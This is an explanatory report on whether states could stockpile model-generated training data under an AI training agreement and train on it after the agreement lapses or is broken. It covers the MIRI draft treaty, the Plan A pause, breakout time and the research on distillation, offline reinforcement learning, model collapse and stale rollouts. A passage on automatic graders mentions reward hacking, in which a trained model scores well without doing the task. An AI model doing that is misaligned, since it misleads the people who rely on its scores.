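# Stockpiling model-generated training data for use after an AI agreement lapses or is broken

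## Why an agreement that stops training may still allow data to be stored

An AI training agreement is a proposed arms-control measure under which states would limit the making of new and more capable AI models. Two detailed proposals, one from late 2025 and one from July 2026, would stop or cap training but leave existing models in use. Those models produce text, computer code and worked solutions to problems, which developers can use to train later models. A state or a company could therefore lawfully generate training data while an agreement held, stockpile it, and train on it after the agreement expired or after breaking it. The stockpile matters to negotiators to the extent that a party with one could build a prohibited model sooner than a party without one.

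### Training, inference and synthetic data

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is computation that changes them. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts pieces of a huge body of text, and after each batch the developer's software adjusts the parameters slightly so that they would have predicted that batch better. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to particular work by giving it examples to imitate or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to high scores. All this computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

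Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a question. It doesn't change the model's parameters, no matter how many outputs the model produces. This is why a limit on training can roughly serve as a limit on capability even while people keep using existing models.

Synthetic data is training data produced by a model rather than collected from people or measurement. Suppose an operator has a model attempt ten thousand mathematics problems with known answers, then saves the correct solutions and discards the rest. This is all inference, because no parameters change. A year later, the operator trains another model, called the student, to imitate the solutions saved from the first, called the teacher.

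If an agreement restricts training but permits generating data, a party can generate data and store it while the agreement holds. The step that changes a model's parameters, training on that data, comes only after the restriction has ended or the party has decided to ignore it. The earlier steps look ordinary, since a company that keeps its chatbot's answers for billing or quality control accumulates similar material. An archive becomes a stockpile when its holder intends to train on it in a way the agreement restricts, and outsiders cannot easily observe that intention.

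### The MIRI draft

The stricter of the two proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until someone can build it safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would monitor AI chips and research that could make training cheaper.

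The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of them, so a treaty could no longer stop people from running those models, but it could still stop large modifications. Runs of up to 10^22 FLOP need no permission, but a developer planning a larger one would have to report it beforehand, with its code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

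DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the proposed ceiling. Sixteen NVIDIA H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The draft therefore requires parties to move every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Its limits apply to training runs, which it defines by the optimisation of a model's parameters, so computation used to generate text does not count towards them.

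Scher and colleagues give several reasons for letting inference continue. People benefit from existing AI services. Allowing inference also encourages countries to join, because those that accept supervision may keep using their chips. The commentary compares this to nuclear safeguards, under which a state may hold nuclear material if inspectors can confirm its peaceful use. Inspectors can also verify that nobody is training a new model much more easily than they can verify that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables can prevent a cluster from training models while still letting it run them.

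This reasoning depends on how capable the models are. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They add that if a model could cause catastrophe through inference, or could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. Negotiators of a later agreement would have to reassess what the models of that time could do.

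This reasoning does not fully address stored data, because a model that is harmless to run may still produce useful data for training other models. Scher and colleagues explain the ban on research by saying that capability grows through both larger computations and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets progress continue through the other. They also attribute the growing capability of models at a fixed training scale to improvements in "algorithms and data". Data is therefore another input to capability, and it can accumulate within the numerical limits, although some of the draft's other rules apply to it.

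### Plan A's training pause

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, the same day as Axios' *First look* (2026). The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. It is a year-by-year scenario in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, describes how the plan would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and move them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. The planners estimate that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. New training runs would pause at the start, while negotiators work out a longer-term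 regime. The parties would probably check the pause by inference-only verification, which uses equipment or inspection to confirm that a data centre is running models and not training them.

Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that existing systems remain available during the pause for inference, commercial products and safety work. The plan allows this because Kokotajlo and his colleagues want AI to produce wealth and help with AI safety research, and both need running models. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. They also expect any agreement to be at risk of collapse and worry that the race would restart quickly, which is one reason they prefer a temporary pause to an open-ended halt.

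Much of the verification equipment is not ready yet. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away, and Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, list inference-only retrofit kits among the devices that engineers should now build and test. Even a perfect kit would show only whether the chips were being used for training. Inspectors would need some other way to learn what the operator later did with the model's output.

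The same issue returns on a larger scale later in Plan A. In Alexander's account, training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and spend roughly ten years using enormous numbers of models at that level to work on safety and other problems. If the agreement bans training beyond the ceiling but allows inference, a decade of output from these models could be far more valuable for training than anything a party might save during the first pause. This conclusion extrapolates from the scenario's timetable and depends on how well data from a weaker model serves to train a stronger one.

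### No binding limit exists yet

Neither proposal is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposal does not exist, and press reports up to 21 November 2026 describe no binding international limit on training.

The United States and China have a channel for talking about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, and the White House said that a new bilateral dialogue on "super intelligence" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, outlined two measures for sharing information. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China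 should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also described a rule against autonomous AI in major military actions. These commitments cover how AI is used, so a state could honour them while training models of any size. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement to establish minimum guardrails for managing AI safety, but the claim is thinly sourced and the article gives no terms.

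Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, a position that The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts with Xi's calls for international cooperation. The White House accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September is domestic. The Associated Press reported that month that it is voluntary and deals with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, none of which is a cap on training. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

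### Breakout time and the three ways restraint ends

Arms-control specialists judge an agreement partly by its breakout time. For AI, this is the time from a party's decision to pursue a prohibited capability to its having that capability. Scher and colleagues define it similarly for superintelligence, and they accept a short breakout time as a drawback of their design. They suggest that if governments destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips for inference preserves the benefits of existing AI, but it shortens breakout time and relies on monitoring. A stockpile could shorten breakout time further, because the party would have done some of the work of generating data before deciding to pursue the capability.

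How much the stored data could help a party depends on how the agreement ends, especially on whether the party still has its declared chips and existing model weights and is free from inspection.

An agreement lapses when it expires. Inspectors then leave, and each party keeps its model weights. Each party normally keeps its data centres too, unless the agreement requires the chips to be destroyed. All parties may resume training on the same day, so a stockpile mainly gives its owner a lead over rivals who saved less. The MIRI draft has no expiry date, so it could lapse only if the parties abandoned it together. Plan A comes closer to a scheduled lapse, because its first pause is meant to be followed by supervised training. Data from the pause could then be used in a permitted training run without any breach, unless the new rules excluded it.

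In a withdrawal, one party leaves openly while the others remain bound. It keeps its weights, but whether it keeps its chips depends on the terms of exit and on whether it obeys them. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and the removal or disabling of the leaver's large chip clusters, so a state that complied would have data but very little to train on. A state that refused would still have its clusters. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 could do it in a little over a day, on the generous assumption that the larger cluster ran as efficiently as the small one. A run meant to surpass the best existing models would have to be much larger. Still, once the inspectors had gone, a state with a big data centre could do the forbidden training quickly, and preparation might take up more of the breakout time than the run itself. The other parties would know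 that their time was limited and could respond.

Covert breakout is secret prohibited training by a party that stays in the agreement. The party has its model weights and may still run models on its declared chips, but inspectors watch those chips, so it would have to train on undeclared hardware. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to locate. For Plan A, Alexander reports a calculation that a state hiding the untraced 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. Because computation is the scarce input here, stored data would shorten that time only if it reduced the hidden chips' work, for instance by supplying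 examples that the declared chips had already generated.

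## What can be generated and stored, and how much training it replaces

A party with a stockpile still has to train a model on it, but the data is ready. The stockpile can hold four main kinds of data: text for pre-training; traces, which are worked solutions or records of actions for a student model to imitate; rollouts, which are a model's own attempts at tasks, stored with their scores; and tasks that a program can grade without human help. These are used at different stages of training and differ considerably in how much work remains to be done later.

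### What it costs to generate data and to train on it

Developers estimate both costs from the size of the model and the amount of text, which they measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6, because the software also has to work out how each parameter should change. With N for parameters and D for tokens:

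- generation ≈ 2 × N × D
- training ≈ 6 × N × D

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, N counts only the active ones. According to its developer's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the MIRI paper's figure of about 3 × 10^24.

Suppose a party has a teacher model with 10^11 active parameters. The party samples 10^14 tokens from the teacher, keeps the best tenth, and later trains a student of equal size for one pass over the kept tokens.

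| Step | Tokens | FLOP | Assumed share of an H100's peak speed | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the data | 10^14 | 2 × 10^25 | 10% | 2.3 million |
| Training on the best tenth | 10^13 | 6 × 10^24 | 40% | 175,000 |

The sizes and efficiencies here are illustrative assumptions. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. Generation usually runs far below that peak, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. In training, the chip processes many tokens together. If an operator raised the efficiency of generation to 20 per cent, the figure in the first row would fall to about 1.2 million chip-days.

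In this example generation takes 3.3 times as many FLOP as training and 13 times as many chip-days. If the party keeps a fraction f of the tokens, generation takes 1/(3f) times as many FLOP as one pass of training on those tokens. That is a third as many if it keeps everything and about 21 times as many if it keeps one token in 64. A selective stockpile therefore moves most of the computation into the period when only inference is lawful. Any saving depends on what the party would have done otherwise. If it would have trained on ordinary web text, the generation is extra computation, and the stockpile can help only by making the student better.

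At roughly four bytes per token, the 10^13 tokens in the example would take up about 40 terabytes and fit on a few hard disks.

Large providers already handle text on this scale. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) put the company's volume in May at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier. At that rate, 10^14 tokens is slightly less than one day's traffic, and one per cent of the traffic would reach 10^14 in about three months. AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the interfaces connecting outside software to its models were processing 32 billion tokens a minute. That stream alone would reach 10^14 tokens in a little over two days. Both counts combine different models and include text the models read as well as text they write, so the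 comparison is only one of scale.

### Text for pre-training

A model can produce pre-training text by rewriting existing documents or by writing new ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested both by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A model with 7 billion parameters rewrote some of the pages in the style of an encyclopaedia and others as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from the pages. The paper compared the loss of models trained on various mixtures of these texts. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

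With larger amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text were no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on textbook chapters did notably worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 per cent. A party would therefore need natural text as well as its stored model-written text, although any developer of large models already has plenty of natural text.

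A speed-up of 5 to 10 times would save an enormous amount of computation, but it would come from the rewriting method, which a party could apply after an agreement ended. Kang and colleagues also compared generators with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Text from the 8-billion-parameter generator trained better models than text from the smallest, but the largest brought no further gain, and its encyclopaedic rewrites were consistently worse. If 30 per cent of the 10^13 tokens in the worked example came from a model with 8 billion parameters, writing them would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 5,600 chip-days at the same assumed efficiency. That is roughly 3 per cent of the chip-days for training the student, before counting the work of reading the original pages. A party that had stored the rewritten text in advance would save only the computation needed to generate it.

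The speed-up may also be smaller for leading models. The experiment used unfiltered web pages, so part of the benefit could have come from cleaning the text, which developers already do by other means. A high share of synthetic text worked less well for larger models than for small ones, and the largest model in the study had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

### Traces

Developers use traces for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a student model learns by imitation. The software goes through a stored solution token by token and adjusts the student to give each next token a higher probability. When the solutions come from a stronger model, developers call the process distillation.

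In January 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning by applying each to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The models are old by now, but the comparison is unusually direct. DeepSeek trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another to imitate 800,000 samples generated with R1, its much larger reasoning model, without any reinforcement learning on the copy itself. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, and the distilled copy solved 72.6 per cent. The distilled copy also did better on science questions (62.1 against 55.0) and on programming (57.2 against 40.2).

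The imitation itself probably took little compute. If each sample were 8,800 tokens long, about R1's average on a set of competition problems from 2024, the formulas above and the same assumed efficiencies imply that R1 would have needed about 60 chip-days to write all 800,000 samples. Training the student on them for one pass would have taken about 40. These figures exclude rejected samples and the compute used to create R1. A stockpile of this kind is far smaller than the one in the worked example, and most of its value comes from the quality of the teacher.

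Distillation doesn't always outperform reinforcement learning by so much. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with a similar one from the French company Mistral. Averaged over several tests, DeepSeek's distilled student scored 71.55 and the one trained only by reinforcement learning scored 58.45. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the averages were 60.71 and 58.91, a gap of less than two points.

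Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, later trained the same Qwen model to imitate 666,000 mathematics traces from a better teacher, an improved version of R1. This student scored 85.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 72.6 for DeepSeek's distilled student. The improved R1 scored 91.4 and the original 79.8, so both students scored below their teachers, but within about seven points. The comparison between the students isn't controlled, because the second set of traces contained only mathematics.

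Traces are therefore most valuable to a party that does not have the teacher's weights. A state or company that can only query a strong model could store the answers and later train its own model on them to gain some of the same ability. A party that has the weights can run the teacher itself, so it benefits from traces mainly when it wants a smaller, cheaper model or wants to speed up the early training of a model with a new design.

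Imitation also leaves out part of what reinforcement learning does. *RASFT* (2026) points out that a stored solution gives only one possible path through a problem, while a student working alone follows its own probabilities. If the student takes a step that isn't in the trace, it has no example of what to do next. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

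### Scored rollouts

In ordinary (online) reinforcement learning, the model makes a fresh batch of attempts after every update. Lu and colleagues note that producing the attempts is often the slowest part. In offline reinforcement learning, the developer produces all the attempts at the start, stores them with their scores, and then trains without further inference. Lu and colleagues call this "infer once, train many", since a developer can reuse the stored set to try different training settings. This method would let a party under a training ban do the slow part lawfully and in advance.

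Their experiment followed that order. After the imitation stage described above, they gave the model 6,068 difficult mathematics questions and had it answer each one eight times. Another model checked the answers against the known solutions. They then removed questions that the model had always got right or always got wrong, along with very long correct answers. This left 30,215 answers, of which 14,512 were correct. Correct answers received a score R of +1 and wrong ones −1, and training minimised

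L = −Σ R × π(answer | question),

where π is the model's typical probability per token of writing that answer. Minimising L makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, so the model also learns from its failures, which a set of successful traces cannot teach. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 85.7 to 90.9 per cent, and on the 2025 examination from 84.2 to 85.6.

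The remaining training stage took very little computation. It used 800 steps of 128 answers each. Even if every answer had been 100,000 tokens long, the training would have taken about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold below which the MIRI draft requires no permission. This suggests that a party with stored rollouts could finish this kind of post-training very quickly.

The gains are smaller than they look, however. Each examination has 30 problems, so the larger gain is one or two problems and the smaller is less than half a problem. The model's answers also grew longer, by about a third on the 2024 problems and by half on the 2025 ones, so some of the improvement came from extra inference. The paper doesn't include an online run from the same starting model, so it doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by using a fixed dataset. Lu and colleagues expect the best examples in the dataset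 to limit offline training, and they expect the method to suit models that are already strong.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compares the methods directly on questions about cause and effect, and finds the largest gains from online reinforcement learning, which trains on fresh attempts by the model. On questions with redundant information, the starting model scored 50.1 per cent. Online reinforcement learning raised this by an average of 40.3 points and imitation by 16.2, while the offline methods did not improve it. On questions that gave too little information, the gains were 30.4 points for online reinforcement learning, 4.7 for imitation and 2.9 for the offline methods.

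The two papers' results may differ because of their starting models. Lu and colleagues refined a model that already solved most of the problems, whereas the causal reasoner still had half of its task to learn. If so, stored rollouts could improve an existing skill but would be a poor replacement for the process of learning a new one. Stored rollouts also become less useful as the student diverges from the model that generated them, though *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and Guo, 2026) reports effective training on rollouts more than 400 updates old.

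### Tasks with automatic graders

A party can also store problems without solutions to imitate, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming exercises with tests. These tasks can be used for online reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* names three things that drew reasoning ability out of its base model: hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers, and enough computation. A task collection supplies the first two. All the attempts and parameter updates still have to wait until training begins, so stored tasks save less computation than stored rollouts do. They save the labour of writing, testing and correcting the problems.

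They also have to match the student's ability. The method that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt each question several times and compares the scores within the group. An attempt with score r receives the weight

A = (r − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because every attempt then scores the same as the average. As long as an agreement permits inference, a party can run its existing models on each task and record how often they succeed. It would then know which tasks are useful for training a model of about the same ability, and would need harder tasks for a stronger one.

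Good graders exist only for some kinds of work. DeepSeek found that fixed rules, or a model comparing a short answer with the correct one, gave dependable scores, but it could not build a grader it trusted for writing and other open-ended work. When a model judges such work freely, the model being trained tends to find ways to score well without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because they took so long to evaluate, and a stored test suite takes just as long to run later.

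### Why a party gains little from its own model's raw output

A student that perfectly imitated everything its teacher wrote would equal the teacher, and a party that has the teacher can copy its weights for nothing. The mathematics of training leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a model writes answer y to a question with probability π(y). Training on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), which makes y more likely. If the party trains the model on its own answers exactly as they come, the average push is

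Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one. The pushes cancel, and only random error remains.

This changes if the party discards the wrong answers. Let R(y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average push is then proportional to Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y), which equals ∇ Σ π(y) R(y). Since Σ π(y) R(y) is the model's chance of being right, training raises that chance. The improvement comes from the grader, which supplies information that the model does not reliably act on.

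R1 solved problems from the 2024 AIME 79.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt. With 64 attempts at each problem, it found the correct answer at least once for 27 of the 30 problems (90.0 per cent), so a perfect grader could have collected correct solutions to those 27. Taking the most common of the 64 answers, which requires no grader, gave 86.7 per cent. The same method raised the score of GPT-4o, a weaker OpenAI model from 2024, only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent.

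Selection only works if the model sometimes solves the problem. R1 failed all 64 attempts at three of these problems, so a grader would have had no correct solution to keep. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, the party has to generate 64 answers to obtain one trace, which is where the factor of 21 in the cost calculation comes from. A poor grader will also keep wrong answers that look right, so selection would be most useful in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked reliably.

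### Toby Ord's argument about inference

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) considers how the growing use of inference affects rules that treat training computation as a fair guide to what a model can do. A model also performs better when it spends more computation on each question, for instance by reasoning for longer. Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times as much pre-training, though the gains often level off after a few factors of ten. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27.

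Ord says a developer can use this extra inference to answer customers, where the benefit ends with the answer, or can save the improved answers and train a model on them. He describes a developer using reasoning models to write large numbers of proofs and programs, testing them, and adding the best to the next model's pre-training data. For essays and other work without a definite right answer, he thinks heavy editing and assessment might serve the same purpose. He says this by itself mainly lets pre-training keep growing after good human text has run short.

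His view that better generators make better data seems to conflict with what Kang and colleagues found about rewriting, but both could be right if the effect depends on the kind of data. Rewriting a web page requires little ability, so a larger model adds nothing, whereas only a strong model can find certain proofs. If this is right, a stockpile of difficult, checked solutions is worth much more per token than one of ordinary prose.

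Ord is more concerned about repetition. A developer could use extra inference to improve a model's answers, train a new model to give those better answers directly, then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each cycle, it played 25,000 games against itself, using a search procedure that looked many moves ahead, and then trained to predict which moves the search had chosen and who had won. Ord calculates that it completed about 1,160 cycles in 40 days. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without the search, the final network was rated 3,055, so training had captured only some of what the search could do.

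A ban on training would stop this cycle halfway through its first round. The party could amplify its existing model and store the results, but it could not train the next model, which is the only one that could produce data for the second round. It could keep adding solutions for as long as the agreement lasted, but they would all come from the same underlying model. Better search methods could improve the stored data during the ban, at least until they reached the plateaus that Ord describes. When training resumed, the party could carry out one distillation step immediately, but it would then have to generate new data like anyone else.

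Ord is unsure that the cycle would work for language models. It might level off early, need ever larger models, or take years of engineering. In October 2025 he noted that no laboratory had yet been seen to use it successfully on them. If it did work, outsiders might not notice, because a company could improve its internal models a great deal without releasing any. Ord therefore sees value in requiring companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them. He also notes that the European Union's AI Act counts inference done for training towards a model's training computation.

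### Model collapse

Critics of synthetic data often point to model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines as a gradual loss of performance when models train repeatedly on their own output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and developed the result in a 2024 paper. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes the finding as a warning that models inevitably degrade when each generation trains on synthetic data alone. If that applied to stockpiles, a large store of model output could be worthless or even harmful.

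A simple case shows why collapse happens and how to avoid it. Suppose someone estimates an average from a batch of real measurements, with a squared error of 1 unit. They generate a new batch of equal size from the estimate, throw the real one away, and estimate again. Each round adds another unit of error, so the error after g rounds of estimation is g, which grows without limit. If they instead keep every batch, including the real one, and estimate from all of them together, the newest batch in round g is only 1/g of the total, and that round adds just 1/g² units. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the data gets somewhat worse but does not collapse.

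*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for models: accumulating synthetic data alongside the real data avoids collapse rather than merely delaying it. Researchers disagree about how much real data is necessary. *Position* (2025) quotes a claim that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to nothing. It argues instead that a steady share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but has not been shown to be necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that performance declines once the amount of synthetic data passes a critical threshold, even with new real data in every round.

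Filtering is the other proposed remedy. *Spend Wisely* (2025) trained models over several rounds on their own mathematics answers, keeping only those that a reward model scored well. When each round used the same amount of data, performance rose at first and then fell despite the filter. When the amount grew each round, performance mostly kept rising, though it declined somewhat after very extensive training. A filter therefore delays the damage, for a time that depends on how much data each round uses.

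Most of this dispute concerns repeated rounds of training on model output, and a party that observes a training ban cannot complete even one. Its stockpile comes from existing models, which learned largely from human text. The closest evidence covers a single round, and the results depended on the type of data. Kang and colleagues saw no degradation from rewritten text at any scale they considered realistic, but mixtures containing generated textbook chapters showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. They did not test checked solutions to mathematics problems, but the distilled students described above improved after training on such solutions.

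Model collapse could matter more after a long agreement, even without a stockpile. DeepSeek found that the web pages in V3's training data already contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, although it had not set out to include them. After ten years of unrestricted inference, new web pages would contain far more model output, and a developer would find it harder to collect the fresh human writing that the remedies for collapse depend on. An archive of the web from before the agreement might then be worth keeping as a source of human writing.

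## How quickly stored data goes stale

Staleness is the training value that stored data loses between its generation and its use. Rollouts lose value as the student model diverges from the model that generated them, and tasks lose value as the student masters them. Traces lose value when a better teacher model appears, and facts lose value when the world changes. A freeze on training stops some of these processes but doesn't affect others, so a stockpile's age in years is a poor guide to its value.

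### Rollouts and the model that wrote them

Reinforcement learning works best with on-policy data, meaning attempts by the current version of the model in training. Attempts by an earlier version or by another model are off-policy. (A "policy" here is a model seen as a rule for choosing the next token.) Stored attempts become off-policy as soon as the first update changes the model in training, and later updates usually make them even less like what that model would produce.

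The standard correction for this gap is the importance ratio. For an answer y to a question x, it is

w(y) = π_now(y | x) / π_old(y | x),

where π_old is the probability of the answer under the model that generated it and π_now is its probability under the current student. If the old model wrote an answer 20 per cent of the time and the student would write it 10 per cent of the time, w is 0.5 and the answer counts half. With these weights, old answers give the same average push as fresh ones, provided that the old model could have written anything the student now writes.

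The correction is right on average but becomes very noisy when the weights are uneven, because a few answers then determine the result. Effective sample size measures the problem:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

A thousand answers have an effective size of 1,000 if their weights are equal, and close to 1 if one answer has nearly all the weight.

Long answers make this much worse, because an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose, for illustration, that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, so that the student typically gives each token a probability within about 2 per cent of the old one. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2. If the total follows a bell curve, the effective share of the sample is e^(−2²), or about 2 per cent, and 30,000 stored rollouts would count as roughly 550.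 With the same drift, the effective share for 1,000-token answers would be 67 per cent. If the drift per token doubled to 0.04, the share for 10,000-token answers would fall to about one ten-millionth.

Real tokens don't drift independently, and most hardly drift. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that a test for whether tokens still fit the current model accepted 80 to 95 per cent of them, even when each batch of rollouts was used for 16 updates. The example still shows why exact correction is impractical for reasoning models, whose answers are often thousands of tokens long.

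### What clipping changes

Developers usually avoid the whole-answer ratio. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, and its derivative GRPO weight each token by its own ratio and then clip. In the usual setting, a token from a good answer stops contributing once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old model, and a token from a bad answer stops contributing once it is less than 0.8 times as likely.

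In the example above, clipping would affect only tokens at least about nine standard deviations from the average. Training would therefore use practically every token, whereas exact correction would leave 2 per cent of the sample. But clipping introduces bias, because the average update to the model is no longer the one that fresh data would give.

Part of the bias arises because a token's own ratio ignores how likely the student is to reach that point in the answer. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, write the missing factor for token t as the product of the ratios ρ of all the tokens before it:

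R = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ₍t−1₎.

If the student would now almost never write the opening of a stored answer, R is close to zero and the rest of the answer should get almost no weight. Token-level training still gives the rest nearly full weight, so the student learns from positions it would now almost never reach by itself.

Clipping also removes some of the most useful tokens. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, examined 90 million tokens from a run on rollouts 256 updates old. The further a token's ratio was from 1, the less certain the model tended to be about which token to produce at that point. The words clipped most often included "Thus" and "verify", which open a new step in an argument. When Zheng and colleagues switched clipping off, the model learned faster from the old data and for a while sometimes matched a model trained on fresh data. Eventually, however,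 training collapsed. *BAPO* (2025) describes another problem with stale data under GRPO: the older the data, the faster the model settles on a narrow range of answers, which leaves it less able to discover new ones.

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, M2PO, averages (log ρ)² over the tokens that clipping could affect and drops the most extreme tokens until the average falls below 0.04. In a model with 32 billion parameters, it removed 0.06 per cent of tokens, compared with 1.22 per cent for ordinary clipping. An average of 0.04 corresponds to a typical log-ratio of 0.2, ten times the drift in the worked example. At that level, exact correction would leave nothing usable for a long answer. M2PO avoids this by controlling only the outliers, which leaves some bias.

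*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) instead compares the old model with a fixed target distribution, so the weights on the data stay the same as the student changes. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates on each batch, a short lag compared with those other researchers have tried. The experiment used diffusion language models, which can fill in many tokens at once rather than writing from left to right.

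### How much lag training tolerates

Most of the evidence comes from research on keeping chips busy during training. In asynchronous training, some chips generate rollouts while others update the model, so the data is always somewhat old. *AReaL* (2025) describes such a system and reports how the age of the data affected a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It measures age in training steps, each containing several updates. The model scored 42.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME when trained on fresh data, but 35.7 per cent when trained with ordinary PPO on data up to eight steps old.

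A modified PPO did better by measuring the clipping range from a recent version of the student instead of the version that generated the data. It reached 41.0 per cent with a limit of eight steps, 38.7 with sixteen and 36.9 with no limit. The model started at 29.3, so the modified PPO kept about 92 per cent of the improvement at eight steps and 60 per cent with no limit.

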